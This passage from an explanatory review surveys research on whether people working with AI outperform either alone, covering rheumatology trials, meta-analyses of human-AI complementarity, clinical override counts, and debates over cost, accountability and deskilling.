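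The system working alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so the physicians who used it did no better than the system itself. The researchers report that physicians often relied on it too much and rarely too little. The physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, far above their accuracy. The time saved could be valuable in a busy clinic, but overconfidence could lead a doctor to stop looking for other explanations too soon. The study used only three cases, so the accuracy figures depend heavily on which diseases the researchers chose. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

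An earlier trial by an overlapping team had almost the opposite result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the other students. Perhaps they used the model to test their own ideas, whereas the physicians used it to reach an answer quickly. But the trials also had different participants, so the time spent may not explain the difference in accuracy.

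## Pooled results, and the dispute over what complementarity measures

The two rheumatology trials had almost opposite results, so neither can show what usually happens when people work with a machine. In a meta-analysis, researchers pool the results of many studies into one average and look for patterns in how the results differ.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several designs or measures.

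The experiments measured performance differently, such as by accuracy or quality ratings, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

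On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

| Type of comparison | Number | Average g against the better party |
|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| Decisions of all kinds | 336 | −0.27 |
| Yes-or-no decisions | 132 | −0.53 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | 34 | +0.19 |

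The gain for creative tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Because the table's groups overlap, it can't show whether the yes-or-no format itself caused the poor results.

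The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation is that people nearly always had the final say. If they give the AI's evidence too little weight, as the radiologists did, they lose more accuracy when the AI is better than they are.

### Results with newer models

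Most of those experiments used AI that predates today's language models, and in 65 of the 370 comparisons the researchers only simulated an AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore built a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself. AI agents find the papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

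Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments). The second result uses only 171 comparisons, because few researchers tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes that the small checks missed. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agreed with 83% of the decisions it rechecked about which papers to include. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

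Medical studies have found similar results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who used a custom language-model system were right 85% of the time if the AI gave its opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first. Clinicians with conventional resources were right 75% of the time. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between it and the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians and language models and found that the two together did not always beat the model alone. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI helped clinicians, especially junior ones, but that the two rarely achieved full complementarity.

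### What the average can't settle

The results in the 2024 meta-analysis vary widely. The estimated standard deviation of the underlying effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. In 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. A hospital therefore can't tell from the average whether its own doctors and software would do the same.

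The average also comes mainly from experiments in which the AI advised and the person decided. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. Its assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI labelled the images it predicted it would judge better than a person, and people labelled the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people who edited an AI's summaries produced worse summaries than people who wrote their own. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work, as in the fact-checking experiment, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

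In many experiments, people also have little to add because they see the same text or image as the machine. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, asked people to estimate house prices and gave them a photograph of each house, while the AI had only a table of data. The photographs increased both the possible gain from working together and the gain people achieved, and the joint estimates were more accurate than those of either the people or the AI alone.

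Participants may also have had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions where participants were told the correct answers. The average g against the better party was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. When the AI explained its predictions, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

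This evidence is tentative because none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback and neither overall average was clearly different from zero. The physicians who treated fictitious patients saw every outcome and still believed the AI's meaningless labels. Many real decision makers never learn whether they were right, so experiments without feedback may closely resemble their situation.

Results can also depend on the choice of questions. The meta-analysis gives more weight to experiments with more participants but ignores how many cases each participant judged, sometimes as few as 15. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed a well-known set of experiments in which people with AI advice had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool to test whether the result would hold for new ones. It did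 for two tasks about the sentiment of texts, but not for law-school admission questions.

Riedl and Weidmann found larger gains when people could converse with the AI. In data from 667 people, participants answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own and GPT-4o answered 71%, while people who used GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o had failed to solve alone. But Kong and colleagues, who analysed part of the same dataset, put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 88.4%, higher than that of the people who used it. The two analyses don't cover exactly the same answers, but the 17-point gap suggests that they also measured the model's accuracy differently. If GPT-4o could solve some of the questions it supposedly failed, people may have improved on those questions just by adopting its answers.

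### Counting corrections in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions for complementarity that depend on how people resolve disagreements. Suppose a doctor judges a case, sees the machine's prediction and then makes a final decision. If the doctor never abandons an answer that the machine shares, then

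gain over the machine = correct overrides − wrong overrides,

gain over the doctor = correct switches to the machine's answer − wrong switches.

Complementarity requires both lines to be positive. The first line is the break-even rule from the first section, under which more than half of all overrides must be correct. If the doctor sometimes abandons an answer that the machine shares, both lines also include the number of errors this corrects minus the number of right answers it discards. These conditions follow from counting, so data can't refute them, but they show where a gain or loss came from.

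Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven studies in which doctors judged first. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Disagreements in which the doctor overrode the AI | Overrides that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
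| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |

The pairs achieved complementarity in the last three studies, where the doctors were more accurate than the AI, but not in the four where the AI was more accurate. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis.

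By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, doctors in the four failures overrode the AI in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and most of those overrides were wrong. With the knee scans, doctors switched to the AI's answer in only 46 of the 284 cases where it was right and they were wrong. They would have done better to override the AI less often, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it.

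The three successes are also uncertain evidence that the AI helped. In the colitis study, the doctors' final decisions included 70 more correct answers than their first judgments. Just over half of that gain came from cases where they changed an answer that the AI had agreed with. The AI gave them no obvious reason to change those answers, so they may have benefited from looking at the case again. The analysis has no comparison group of doctors who took a second look without AI. Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, and Campagner and colleagues say they did not design the analysis as a controlled test.

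### Is beating both parties the right test?

Hemmer and colleagues treat the goal of collaboration as doing better than either the person or the algorithm alone. They separate the potential gain from the gain people achieve, to identify why a pair falls short. In the first section's example, the potential gain over the algorithm is the 96 patients whom only the doctor diagnoses correctly. A pair needs different evidence or a different machine if its potential is small, and a better way of working together if it wastes the potential it has.

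Ferrario and colleagues think complementarity is too narrow to serve as the standard for teams of people and AI. It has little theory behind it, and researchers can measure it only once they know the true answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide what to do with the next patient. It is also relative to how accurate the person and the machine are alone, so a very inaccurate pair can achieve it and still be unsafe. No team can achieve it if the machine is already perfect.

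Their last objection is that complementarity ignores the size of a gain and the effort behind it. They give the example of a forensic examiner who compares recorded voices with the help of software. The two usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly, but the examiner must document every extra check for court, which delays other cases. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost:

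net gain = reduction in error compared with the better party − λ × cost,

where λ is the smallest improvement that would justify one unit of cost.

In the first section's example, if the doctor and the algorithm both judge all 1,000 patients and the hospital treats only those whom both flag, they get 20 more patients right than the algorithm alone. At two minutes per patient, the doctor spends 100 minutes for each additional correct diagnosis. If the doctor judges only the 240 patients whom the algorithm flags, the gain is the same, but the doctor spends only 24 minutes for each. The usual test of complementarity treats the two arrangements as equally good.

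Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside others such as validation on the relevant patients, staff training and monitoring after updates. In their view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. They advise regulators not to require it, because organisations would then aim for a relative measure instead of a reliable service.

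The two sides are largely answering different questions. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis needs evidence that the whole process is reliable, and it may not be, even if the person and machine together are more accurate than either alone, because both could be weak. A hospital deciding whether its doctors should review every prediction needs to know whether the review adds anything, and comparing the combined accuracy with that of the doctors alone and the machine alone answers that. This comparison relies on past cases, but so does every measure of accuracy. If the machine is perfect, complementarity is impossible, and the test correctly shows that a person can't make its decisions more accurate.

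*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* offers a third view, that the relevant clinical question is whether physicians do better with AI than without it. That comparison is enough for a hospital that isn't allowed to automate the decision, but lawmakers deciding whether to keep requiring human oversight also need to know how well the AI does alone.

### Keeping a person for reasons other than accuracy

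Vaccaro and colleagues note that rare errors in medicine and bail decisions can be extremely harmful. If people prevent enough of those errors, they may be worth including even if the AI alone is more accurate on average. This is still a claim about decision quality. A hospital can test it by weighting errors by their harm, and should not assume that people catch the worst ones.

Accountability is a separate reason, since patients and defendants may want an identifiable person to answer for a decision. But a doctor who can't tell when the machine is wrong can't prevent its errors, even if they take the blame for them. Ferrario and colleagues warn that collaboration may shift the burden onto users, who have to monitor the machine constantly. A hospital could instead take responsibility for choosing, testing and monitoring the system, and name someone who must explain its decisions and correct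 them on appeal.

Another reason is the risk, raised by Lange, that people who always defer lose the skill to notice errors. Campagner and colleagues recommend protecting that skill by making people judge before they see the prediction, or by having the machine sometimes withhold its advice. But patients may be harmed if this makes decisions less accurate. Suppose the five-point gap between the AI alone and the better group of clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* is real. Giving clinicians the final say in all of 1,000 cases would then cause about 50 more wrong diagnoses, while giving it to them in 100 cases chosen at random would cause about five. Practising on past cases would cause none, but it would take up clinicians' time. The pooled experiments can't show how much practice is enough, because they did not measure whether people kept their skills over the long term.
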